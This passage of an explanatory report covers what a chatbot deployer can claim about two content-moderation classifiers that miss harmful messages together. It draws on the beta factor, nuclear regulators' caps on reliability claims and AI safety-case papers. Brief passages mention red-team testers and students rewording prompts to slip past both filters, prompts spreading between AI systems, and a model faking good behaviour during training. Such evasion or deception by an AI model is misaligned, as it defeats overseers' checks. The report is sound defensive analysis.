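Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI all make content-safety classifiers, so their auditors may see some records relevant to lineage. But the published commitments don't mention those classifiers or call for auditors to compare different companies' models. Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, which also sell moderation services, are not among the six. A deployer that wants a lineage audit will have to arrange one and persuade both vendors to take part.

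### Why the auditor must also count joint misses

Even if the auditor proved that A and B share no weights, data, labels or policy texts, the difficulty effect could still make them miss the same messages. The auditor should therefore also run both services on the same harmful messages and count the joint misses.

Confidential access makes that test better than one the deployer could run alone. Both vendors can commit to their models before the auditor chooses the messages. If the test runs on attested hardware, neither vendor can see the messages or train on them, which also protects the students' privacy. The auditor then needs to give the deployer only the counts of separate and joint misses.

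The auditor needs as many labelled messages as the deployer would, and should use the deployer's own thresholds.

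## How do other safety-critical industries treat components they cannot inspect?

Most deployers will have to rely on two services that no auditor has examined. Chemical plants and nuclear power stations face a similar problem when they install two protection devices and can't rule out a shared weakness. Their engineers and regulators still accept such pairs, but limit how much risk reduction an operator can claim for the second device in its safety case. An operator that wants to claim more has to provide more evidence.

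### The beta factor

Suppose a chemical plant fits two pressure sensors to a tank, and either one can shut the inlet valve. Each sensor fails to respond on 1% of the occasions when the pressure gets too high. If they failed independently, both would fail on 0.01% of those occasions. But a technician might miscalibrate both sensors on the same day, or the same corrosive vapour might damage both. Engineers allow for this with the beta factor (β), the fraction of one channel's failures that they assume will take out the other as well. If each channel fails with probability p, then

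probability that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidence. For the two sensors, the formula gives these results:

| Beta | Times both sensors fail, out of 10,000 dangerous pressure rises |
|---|---|
| 0 (independence) | 1 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 5% | 5.9 |
| 10% | 10.8 |
| 100% | 100 |

With a beta of 5%, the second sensor cannot reduce failures by more than a factor of 20, however good both sensors are. Making each sensor ten times as reliable would make an independent pair a hundred times as reliable, but at a beta of 5% the pair improves only about twelvefold, because shared causes already account for most of the joint failures.

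For two equally reliable channels that seldom fail, beta nearly equals phi. But phi comes from counting failures, while engineers often get beta from a checklist. The best-known checklist is in part 6 of IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems. The engineer answers questions on topics such as the channels' physical separation, their diversity and the analysis of possible common causes of failure. Each good answer adds points, and a higher total gives a lower beta.

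*Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, an appendix to the textbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, lists the points used in a related method, with two maximum scores for each question. In the first column, pairing an electronic channel with a mechanical or pneumatic one earns up to 100 points for diversity, and pairing a programmable channel with hard-wired electronics earns up to 70. Putting programmable channels in separate rooms earns up to 95 points for separation, and putting them on separate circuit boards earns up to 85. These scores are expert judgements about what usually helps, so the resulting beta is an informed assumption about the pair, not a measurement.

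Periodic testing complicates the calculation. A sensor that fails undetected stays broken until the next test, so both sensors are most likely to be out of action just before a test. If the plant tests both on the same day each year, the probability that both are out of action is about a third higher than the product of their average failure probabilities, even at a beta of zero. This is another case of the difficulty effect, with time since the last test playing the role of message difficulty. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a workshop for engineers, covers the effects of imperfect testing and common causes.

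The basic formula also has a narrow scope. IGEM, the British professional body for gas engineers, notes that it applies to two devices when the concern is that both will fail. The IEC (2010) says its own method quantifies "hardware-related common cause failures", so it leaves out mistakes in software.

### Limits on what a nuclear operator may claim

*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains why software needs separate treatment from hardware. Simple hardware mostly fails at random, so two identical parts will seldom break at the same moment without a common cause. A software fault is there from the start, and certain inputs trigger it. If two copies of a program receive such an input, both will fail, and even two different programs may both fail.

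ONR therefore caps the reliability that operators may claim. The first two limits in the table come from ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014, last revised in 2020), and the others come from the guide.

| What the operator makes a claim about | Best failure probability it can normally claim |
|---|---|
| Common-cause failure in a simple system | 1 in 100,000 demands |
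| Common-cause failure in a complex or novel system | Perhaps 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000 |
| One computer-based safety system | 1 in 10,000 |
| Several low-integrity computer-based systems, taken together | About 1 in 10 |
| A computer-based system without a robust justification | About 3 in 10 |

The fourth limit concerns operators who combine several small reliability claims into one large one, much as a deployer might be tempted to do. ONR warns inspectors about this because it is hard to tell whether the systems' software could fail together. If an operator wants credit for fewer than 1 failure in 10 demands (occasions when the system has to act), the inspector should consider holding each system to the stricter standards for safety systems.

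The reactor protection at the Sizewell B power station had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. The designers could reach this figure by multiplying the failure rates of two systems, a primary one that failed once in 1,000 demands and a secondary one that failed once in 10,000. They justified the multiplication by arguing that the secondary system was simple and based on hardware.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers it an "open question" whether anyone can show that two complex computer-based systems are independent enough to multiply their claimed failure probabilities. Where a failure could release large amounts of radioactive material and the operator needs a failure probability below 1 in 10,000, ONR expects the second system to be simple and hardware-based. As a special case, it may accept two different computer-based systems after an independent assessment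 of everything that could make them fail together.

Testing helps little at these levels of reliability. ONR's guide calls for about 46,000 tests without a failure to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence. By the same arithmetic, supporting the Sizewell B figure would take about 46 million tests.

ONR cites research on a different approach, in which the assessor quantifies the doubt about independence. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) derives cautious failure probabilities for a pair of software channels and shows how to update them after a run of demands without failure. A simplified calculation shows why the doubt matters. Suppose an assessor accepts Sizewell B's two separate failure rates and is 90% confident that the pair fails no more often than it would if the channels were independent. In the remaining 10% of cases, the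 pair is at worst only as reliable as its better channel, which fails once in 10,000 demands. The expected failure rate is then about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the product of the two separate rates. To stay within twice that product, the assessor would need to be 99.9% confident.

ONR's draft revision of its principles, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), no longer gives a number in its principle on common-cause failure. It keeps the reasoning that common causes limit a system's reliability and that adding redundant equipment does not remove the limit. If an operator uses two programmable systems because it can't demonstrate the reliability of one, the design should support a demonstration that they don't share systematic faults. The consultation on the draft closed on September 18, and ONR (2026) planned to publish the final version by the end of the year.

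### What counts as different

Regulators also need a way to judge how different two systems are. ONR's 2014 principles list different manufacturers, design teams, components, working principles and physical methods as examples of diversity. In the United States, Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* sorts the differences into six categories. The table adds a rough equivalent for content safety.

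| Category | In a reactor | For a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Digital and analogue electronics | A language model and pattern-matching rules |
| Equipment | Different processors | Different base models |
| Function | Control rods and boron injection, which both stop the reaction | Blocking a message and suspending an account |
| Human | Separate design teams | Separate labellers and policy writers |
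| Signal | Temperature and pressure | The user's question and the chatbot's answer |
| Software | Different algorithms | Different fine-tuning or prompts |

Preckshot ranks equipment differences by how much diversity they add. Fundamentally different designs from two manufacturers rank first, fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer rank second, and the same design from two manufacturers ranks third. By this ranking, a deployer that buys Llama Guard 3 from two hosting companies has less diversity than one that buys two fundamentally different classifiers from one vendor.

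The later *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has seven categories of difference because it separates the manufacturer from the processing equipment. It also groups combinations of differences into three strategies: different technologies, different approaches within one technology, and different versions of one approach. Two moderation services that both run on language models would probably belong to the last group. The researchers drew on industry experience and expert knowledge, so the categories can help an assessor look for shared weaknesses but can't provide a joint failure rate.

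US policy relies less on numerical limits. Under the NRC's 1993 policy, an applicant must assess whether its digital systems are vulnerable to common failures, in which redundant channels fail together. It must then assume that each such failure happens during each accident in its safety analysis, and show that the plant can cope. If a failure could disable a safety function, the applicant normally needs a different means of performing that function or an equivalent function.

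In August 2022, Dorman, in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk calculations to justify their protection, even without a separate automatic backup. The NRC's *Proposed Expanded Policy for Digital I&C CCFs* kept the existing route and added the risk-based one. The commissioners issued their decision on May 25, 2023, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2022 Commission Papers*, and Veil told the regulator's staff about the change in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*. Staff now review applications under the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which covers common-cause failures from hidden design defects.

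### When the manufacturer holds the evidence

The closest precedent for a hosted moderation service is the "smart" instrument. A modern temperature sensor or valve controller often contains a microprocessor and built-in software (firmware). The plant operator can adjust a few settings but can't change what the device does, and the manufacturer treats its code and development records as trade secrets.

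ONR doesn't accept commercial secrecy as a reason to skip the assessment. Parkes (2022), in *Regulatory Expectations for the Justification of COTS Components in the UK*, explains that the operator's assessors should see the manufacturer's evidence, often under a non-disclosure agreement. ("COTS" means commercial off-the-shelf.) The assessment has two parts:

1. The assessors check how the manufacturer developed the device. Most manufacturers design for general industry, so the assessors usually compare their work with IEC 61508 and not with nuclear standards.
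2. People independent of the manufacturer examine the finished device, using different methods from the manufacturer's own where they can. They may analyse the source code, run tests or study records from earlier use.

If the assessors find a gap, the operator has to explain why it doesn't matter or do extra work to compensate. Energiforsk's *UK licensing challenges*, a set of slides about British practice, gives examples of this extra work. The operator might review the CVs of the manufacturer's staff, the manufacturer might test individual software modules, and either might run statistical tests.

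The consequences of a refusal depend on how much the plant relies on the device. ONR expects operators to make reasonable efforts to obtain the source code for every computer-based system. An operator that fails must show that it tried and that it had no practical alternative. After that, the treatment varies with the safety class:

| Class | Failure probability the operator wants to claim | If it can't get the source code |
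|---|---|---|
| 3 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 | ONR may accept the device with a broad range of other evidence, such as additional testing |
| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 | Statistical testing may be appropriate, with a justification |
| 1 | Better than 1 in 1,000 | ONR's guide treats rigorous source-code analysis as a requirement of good practice |

A manufacturer's silence doesn't automatically rule out its product, but it makes a strong claim much harder to support. For the least critical devices, certificates can replace some of the missing evidence, but the operator still has to check what the test house examined, which standard it used, and whether the result applies to the planned use. A deployer could ask the same questions about a vendor's benchmark score.

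Smart instruments from different makers could contain the same processor or bought-in software, much as two moderation services can contain the same Llama model. A search of regulators' and industry documents found no confirmed case of such hidden overlap. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because operators assess these instruments in confidence. UK practice also focuses on whether one device is fit for its purpose, so an overlap would emerge only if someone compared two devices' records.

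ONR requires operators that claim very high reliability through software diversity to show that the systems differ in every respect, including the programming language, support software, design and staff. Any exception should reduce the reliability they claim.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A deployer can't use a beta factor from the process industry. The checklist for estimating it was designed for circuit boards and cables, and can't predict how widely beta varies between pairs of AI filters. In Yang's test of filters for AI agents, the two Claude judges' shared misses correspond to a beta of about 46%, while the pattern-matching rules paired with one of those judges would have a beta of zero.

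The nuclear limits don't transfer either. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would have no effect on the homework chatbot, whose services together miss 1.2% of harmful messages. The limit of 1 in 10 for several low-integrity systems would be stricter than the evidence warrants, since the deployer has measured a much better result. ONR set its limits partly because reactor protection systems fail too rarely for anyone to count their joint failures. The chatbot's deployer could count its services' joint misses directly, and for messages like the ones it tested, that count is better evidence than any assumed factor.

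But the count doesn't stay valid as long as it would for a sensor. A plant operator controls when its instruments get new firmware, and ONR expects the operator to analyse and test every software change. ONR also expects the tested system to have the same configuration as the one in use. By those standards, after an unannounced model update the deployer would be operating a system it had not tested.

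A larger difference is that a student may deliberately look for wording that both services will pass, while a physical process such as boiling water does not adapt to its sensors. ONR covers deliberate attacks under separate cybersecurity guidance, and its statistical tests assume that demands arrive in a known pattern. A beta factor relies on a similar assumption and would be little help in estimating the risk from a user who learns from each refusal.

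The burden of proof seems easier to apply to content-safety services than the numbers. A nuclear operator that can't show that two systems differ has to claim less for the pair, even if nobody has found a shared fault. A deployer could likewise claim less when a vendor won't answer its questions, especially for harms, languages and kinds of user that the deployer's test didn't cover. It could also follow the American practice of assuming that both channels fail, and work out what would then stop a student from getting instructions for self-harm. For the homework chatbot, this might be only the main model's refusal.

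## What can a safety case honestly claim about two services?

The homework chatbot's deployer knows from its test that service A misses 5% of harmful messages, service B misses 4%, and both missed 24 of the 2,000 test messages, or 1.2%. It may also have some answers from the vendors about how they built the services. It now has to decide what to claim in its safety case, and that choice can change the stated risk by a factor of twenty.

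### Four possible claims

The table lists the claims from the most modest to the most ambitious.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who holds it | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit: both services are running, but the case relies only on the better one | Settings, logs and the better service's own miss rate | The deployer | The better service changes, stops working or lacks a category that the policy needs |
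| Measured: together, the services miss no more than a stated share of harmful messages under stated conditions | A joint test on labelled messages | The deployer | Unrepresentative messages, wrong labels or a change since the test |
| Diversity: the services fail differently because they have different lineages | Complete lineage lists or an audit of both vendors, plus a reason to expect different misses | The vendors, their suppliers and the developers of their base models | A shared component, or shared misses despite separate lineages |
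| Independence: the services fail independently, so their miss rates multiply | A joint test large enough to rule out any important dependence | Usually nobody | More joint misses than multiplication predicts |

Even the no-credit claim needs evidence, because a service can be switched on without screening anything. Microsoft's filter, for example, lets requests through during an outage. The deployer therefore needs logs showing that the service returned a verdict on each message. With those logs, the claim holds whatever the two services have in common, since B would still miss only 4% even if it turned out to run the same base model as A.

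A claim that two services are diverse doesn't establish their joint miss rate, which could be anywhere between zero and 4% even if their lineages are entirely separate. A deployer can honestly write "different base models, training data unknown" and give this as a reason for choosing the pair, but it can't lower the stated risk because of it.

### How the claim changes the stated risk

Suppose students send the chatbot 10 million messages a month, and one in a thousand is harmful. The services then have 10,000 harmful messages to catch.

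| Claim | Stated joint miss rate | Harmful messages past both services each month |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | 4% | 400 |
| Measured, best estimate | 1.2% | 120 |
| Measured, upper end of the 95% interval | 1.8% | 180 |
| Diversity | No figure of its own, so 4% | 400 |
| Independence | 0.2% | 20 |

The 4% is the highest joint miss rate consistent with the two separate rates, but it is itself an estimate, based on B's 80 misses in 2,000 messages, and its 95% interval extends to about 5%. A cautious deployer would therefore compare 5% for the better service alone with 1.8% for the pair, which still credits the second service with a substantial reduction in misses.

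If the deployer's board accepts a joint miss rate of up to 2%, the measured claim is good enough and the no-credit claim isn't. If the board insists on 1%, only the independence claim, which the test has already contradicted, meets the target. The deployer would then need better services or another safeguard.

The main model may still refuse a message that gets past both services. Suppose it refuses 90% of the harmful messages in the test. Multiplying again gives 0.12% as the share of harmful messages that get an answer, but this assumes that the model's failures are independent of the services' failures. A request for a poison recipe that reads like chemistry homework could get past all three. The deployer can check by sending the chatbot the 24 messages that both services missed. If the main model answers 12 of them, the true figure for the test set is 0.6%, five times as high.

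### A claim that the test supports

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) set out one main claim and support it with smaller claims, each with its own evidence. The homework chatbot's deployer could do the same on a smaller scale. Its main claim might read:

> Services A and B together let through no more than 1.8% of the harmful messages that students send to the homework chatbot in English. "Harmful" means prohibited by version 3 of the content policy. The figure applies to the thresholds and service versions recorded in the test of November 16, 2026. It does not cover images, other languages, child sexual abuse material or students who reword blocked messages. The claim expires on February 16, 2027, or as soon as a retesting trigger occurs.

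The supporting argument could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Few harmful messages got past both services | 24 of 2,000, with a 95% interval of 0.8% to 1.8% | Another sample could give a different result |
| The test messages resemble live ones | A random sample of September and October traffic | Students' topics and slang change during the year |
| The labels are right | New reviewers relabelled a mixed batch without seeing the verdicts | Reviewers may not recognise slang that the services also miss |
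| The live system matches the tested one | Saved settings and the version names in the logs | A vendor may update a model without changing its name |
| The deployer will notice a change | 300 control messages sent to both services each week | A small set may not reveal a change that affects one topic |

Clymer and colleagues' example has a counterpart to the fourth row. The developer in their example must show that the safeguards in the test are a "conservative proxy" for the live ones, meaning the live ones are at least as good. The testers must also be more skilled than the people the safeguards are meant to stop. The deployer's test had no such testers, so its claim has to exclude students who reword blocked messages. To include them, the deployer would have to pay people to attack the whole system.

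Any of these events should trigger a new test:

- A vendor announces an update, or a new version name appears in the logs.
- More verdicts change in the weekly control set than changed when the deployer repeated part of the original test.
- The deployer rewrites its policy or changes how its software prepares messages for the services.
- The chatbot opens to a new age group, country or language.
- Someone reports a harmful message that both services passed and that is unlike anything in the test.

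A changed threshold calls only for a recount from the recorded scores.

Until it has retested, the deployer can often still claim the miss rate of a service that hasn't changed. If only B changes, the deployer can claim A's 5%, and if only A changes, it can claim B's 4%. If both change, the deployer has no current figure, so a contract that fixes the version of even one service is valuable.

How quickly the deployer must act depends on the harm. Clymer and colleagues give their developer one month to correct a problem. They support this with a simulation in which someone publishes a method that defeats all the safeguards, and the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit. They call the one-month period arbitrary and warn that such a case is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests. A single answer with self-harm instructions may be enough to cause harm, so after a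 trigger, the homework chatbot's deployer should immediately set stricter thresholds or block the riskiest topics.

### Where the independence claim fails

The independence claim is shorter and sounds more impressive:

> Services A and B come from different vendors and use different base models, so they fail independently. A misses 5% of harmful messages and B misses 4%. Together they therefore miss 0.2%.

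The first half of the opening sentence may well be true, and the multiplication is correct. The argument fails at "so they fail independently", because services with different base models can still share labels and be subject to the difficulty effect. The test also contradicts this claim, with 24 joint misses where independence predicts about 4.

A safety case could start with pessimistic miss rates and hope that the pessimism makes up for any dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo heard this argument from engineers working on the licence for a protection system with two software channels. The engineers considered their failure rates for the separate channels so cautious that the product would be safe even if the channels' failures were somewhat dependent. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that nobody has checked whether the caution about the failure rates offsets the optimism about independence.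 For the homework chatbot, even doubling the miss rates to 10% and 8% isn't cautious enough, because their product is 0.8% and the measured joint miss rate is 1.2%.

The two researchers' own method, already applied to Sizewell B, starts from the assessor's doubt that the pair does at least as well as an independent one. If the doubt is d, then

expected joint miss rate ≤ (1 − d)·p1·p2 + d·(the smaller of p1 and p2)

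With 10% doubt about independence, the deployer would estimate a joint miss rate of 0.58% for services A and B. It would need 26% doubt to reach the measured 1.2%. A deployer that had run no joint test might find 10% doubt reasonable and still state about half the true risk. After seeing 24 joint misses, it should have very little confidence that the services are independent.

The method is more useful when a test finds no joint misses. In one of Littlewood and Povyakalo's examples, each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessor starts with 10% doubt. Before any testing, the assessor can claim a joint failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. After 2,000 demands without a joint failure, the assessor can claim about 1 in 50,000.

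However, the result depends heavily on the initial doubt. For a more reliable pair and a target of 1 in a million, an assessor with 10% doubt needs 43,667 demands without a joint failure, while one with 1% doubt needs only 1,055, about forty times fewer. Evidence of separate lineage could earn some credit indirectly by justifying a lower doubt, but it is hard to see how a deployer with partial answers from two vendors could defend 1% over 10%.

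### What AI safety cases assume about layers

Published work on AI safety cases is recent, and most of it concerns much larger risks than a homework chatbot's. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do the harmful thing, and in a control case, that safeguards would prevent it. A deployer that relies on moderation services is making a control case, so it has to say how well its safeguards work together.

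Clymer and colleagues' 2025 example safety case, written with researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, avoids the independence question by testing nearly all the safeguards together. It builds on the institute's five-step guide to evaluating safeguards. The hypothetical developer has trained its assistant to refuse harmful requests and added a classifier for requests, another for answers, and a system for banning accounts. Testers try to get a set of harmful requests past these safeguards, and the developer records how long it takes them. Because the safeguards are tested together, the developer doesn't need to know each classifier's miss rate or how much their misses overlap.

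Account bans are the main exception. Testers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for weaknesses, so the developer doesn't ban anyone during the main test. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time to a tester's total whenever the live system would have banned them.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an earlier framework, treats independence as something a developer has to argue for. For example, if a malicious prompt could spread from one AI system to another, the developer could argue that the systems have "decorrelated vulnerabilities", so that one prompt is unlikely to work on many of them. The framework also rejects a simple formula that treats the risks from many AI systems as independent, partly because developers would react to one failed attempt by tightening their controls on the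 rest.

Policy documents tend to make looser claims. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) suggests "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", so that others still work if one fails. That passage doesn't explain how to tell whether the layers are independent. The November update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, more carefully says that layers can prevent harm even if one of them fails. This is true even of services A and B, although their misses are clearly correlated. Alotaibi and Ahmed found similarly loose claims in technical work on layered safeguards, which often infers that safeguards fail differently because they look different.

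Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, address the question for alignment methods, which aim to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. They imagine ten safety measures that each fail 10% of the time. If the measures fail independently, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times. If they always fail together, all ten fail one time in ten, so using ten measures is no safer than using one.

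They then compare seven real methods against seven conditions that could make a method fail. Three of the cheapest methods train a model on people's ratings, on another AI's ratings, or on labels from a weaker model. All three could fail if, for example, a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer were as hard as producing it. Two other methods have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, or change a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. These two have only one failure condition clearly in common.

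Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory. They reached each entry in their comparison by reasoning and measured no joint failures, so the comparison is closer to a lineage list than to the deployer's test. They also say researchers should often prefer a method with unusual failure conditions over a more reliable one that fails alongside existing methods. This advice may be sensible in research, where it helps to develop several different approaches. But a deployer that followed it blindly could choose an independent service that misses 40% of harmful messages and end up with a worse pair than before.

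### How much credit should the second service get?

Engineers who defend layering say that critics conclude too much from the evidence against independence. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) call the negative view of software diversity "somewhat unfair". They point to Airbus flight-control systems with diverse software, which had by then flown for many years with apparently no critical failure. Littlewood and Povyakalo add that diverse pairs are hard to assess, and that this is a barrier to using one of the most promising routes to very high reliability.

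Radpour (2026) similarly argues, in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, that evaluators of AI agents in laboratories should measure how reliable the person and the agent are together. Safety benchmarks usually grade the agent alone, but an agent that makes mistakes can still be a useful second check on people, who get tired and overlook hazards. Radpour regards uncorrelated errors as the main source of this benefit.

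If a regulator gave no credit without proof of independence, the deployer of the homework chatbot might cancel one of its two contracts to save money, even though service B catches 76 of the 100 messages that A misses. With both services, 120 harmful messages a month reach the main model. That would rise to 500 if the deployer kept only A, or 400 if it kept only B.

Critics worry more about what people do once they believe an impressive figure. A deployer with 0.2% in its safety case might relax its thresholds to reduce complaints about false alarms, or stop sending borderline messages to human reviewers. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety assurance specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call a case "paper safety" when it merely confirms what an organisation already wanted to do. They think much of the AI literature uses the term "safety case" without enough of the method.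 In one published template about cyberattacks, they found a claim with no argument connecting it to its evidence. The claim that two services fail independently because they come from different vendors has the same gap.

Extra layers also add false alarms, which a joint miss rate doesn't measure. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 100 harmless prompts to an unprotected model, it refused 8. The single safeguard that caused the most refusals raised this to 39, and all seven together raised it to 83. Some of their safeguards changed the prompt or the model's instructions, which two moderation services don't do, so the chatbot's deployer shouldn't expect such a large increase. But the deployer should still report the pair's false-alarm rate next to its joint miss rate.

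The two sides are closer on measurement than on the value of layers in general. Radpour asks for joint reliability, and Alotaibi and Ahmed advise measuring the assembled system. Dung and Mai call for empirical work on shared failures. Feakins and colleagues accept testing as one part of a safety case but don't think it is enough. In their comparison, an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and not crashing during tests is only part of the evidence. They want the safety argument to begin during development and continue until the system is retired.

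Feakins and colleagues' standard is hard to meet for anyone who buys hosted services. The deployer took no part in the vendors' choice of base models and labels, and it can't reconstruct those decisions from a test. It can document its own decisions, such as why it chose these two services, what it asked the vendors and what it will do when one of the services changes. Its safety case would still be incomplete by that standard, which is a good reason to keep the main claim narrow.

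The harder disagreement is about conditions the test didn't cover. Suppose a new slang term for a drug spreads through schools next spring. If A and B share a base model, they are more likely to both miss it, and a test from last November may not reveal this. Separate lineage would offer some reassurance, but nobody could say how much. It is probably fairest to give the second service full credit for the measured reduction within the stated conditions, and none outside them until the deployer has tested again. A safety case could then count a useful pair without proof of independence, but it couldn't include a figure that nobody has measured.

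Reviewers disagree about how best to catch an overconfident safety case. In their 2024 framework, Clymer and colleagues recommend a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is unsafe and the evaluators weigh both sides. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Whichever side is right, a deployer can get much of the benefit by paying someone outside the project to look for harmful messages that both services let through and recording what they find.

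### Pairing a service with a control the deployer can inspect

Instead of buying a second service, a deployer can pair one vendor's classifier with a control of its own, such as a list of patterns, a limit on topics or a rule for suspending accounts. The deployer knows exactly how it built the control and decides when to change it, so the lineage and version problems remain only for the vendor's classifier.

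Such a control can be useful even if it performs poorly on its own. For each set of three judges from the four in the main test, Yang counted the missed dangerous actions that an extra filter would catch. When requests for human review counted as misses, the pattern-matching rules caught 86 in total across the four sets, and the remaining judge caught 22. When those requests counted as catches, the totals were closer, at 31 and 21. Under the stricter count, even a crude blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, caught 9 that the judges had let through.

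The homework chatbot's deployer could add a pattern list to its existing pair and run it on the same 2,000 messages. If the list misses 65% of harmful messages but catches 9 of the 24 that got past both services, the joint misses fall to 15, or 0.75%, and the upper end of the interval falls from 1.8% to about 1.2%. These figures are valid only if the deployer wrote the list before reading those 24 messages. If it wrote patterns to match them, it would need new messages to test the list.

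A list can be easy to inspect and still miss harmful content. Yang makes this distinction, and notes that a pattern can't recognise every threat that a language model can. An attacker who knows the rules can also write something that matches none of them. For example, a student who discovers that the chatbot blocks a certain word will soon try a different spelling.

For a few very simple controls, a deployer may be able to multiply after all. Littlewood and Rushby consider a system in which one channel is complex and sometimes fails, while the other is so simple that it may have no dangerous faults at all. They call the simple channel "possibly perfect". Their argument has four steps:

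1. If the simple channel has no fault, the pair never fails.
2. If it does have a fault, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the complex channel does.
3. The simple channel either has a fault or doesn't before any demand arrives, so the difficulty of a particular demand has no bearing on the matter.
4. The probability that both fail is therefore at most the complex channel's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the simple channel has a fault.

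The product in the fourth step uses the probability that the simple channel is faulty, whereas the independence claim uses its failure rate. This difference avoids the difficulty effect.

Suppose the deployer creates a mode for younger children in which the chatbot can display only passages from a library that teachers have checked. A short program compares each outgoing passage with the library and blocks anything that isn't in it. An assessor who has studied the code and the tests estimates a 1% probability that the program has a flaw. Service A still screens the children's questions and misses 5% of harmful ones. The probability that a harmful question gets past A and leads to text from outside the library is at most 5% × 1%, or 0.05%.

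The 0.05% figure is an average over the assessor's uncertainty. There is a 99% chance that the true rate is zero and a 1% chance that it is as high as 5%, so the deployer shouldn't expect to observe 0.05% in its logs. The assessor also has to be sure about both numbers. If one person misread the policy when setting up both the test of A and the program, both numbers could be wrong for the same reason. Littlewood and Rushby treat this dependence between an assessor's beliefs as a separate problem. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

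The argument works for the library because a short program can check exactly whether a passage is in it. The deployer can't call a pattern list or a second classifier possibly perfect, because no short program can check that a freely written answer contains nothing harmful. The stronger claim also requires a much less capable chatbot, since children in this mode can no longer ask for an explanation in different words.

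A middle option is to run an open-weight classifier, such as WildGuard, on the deployer's own machines. The deployer can keep its version fixed, read what its developers published about its training, and rerun it on old messages whenever the hosted service changes. Some messages will still be hard for both the classifier and the hosted service for the same reasons, and the two may even share a base model. The deployer therefore has to count the messages that both miss for this pair too.
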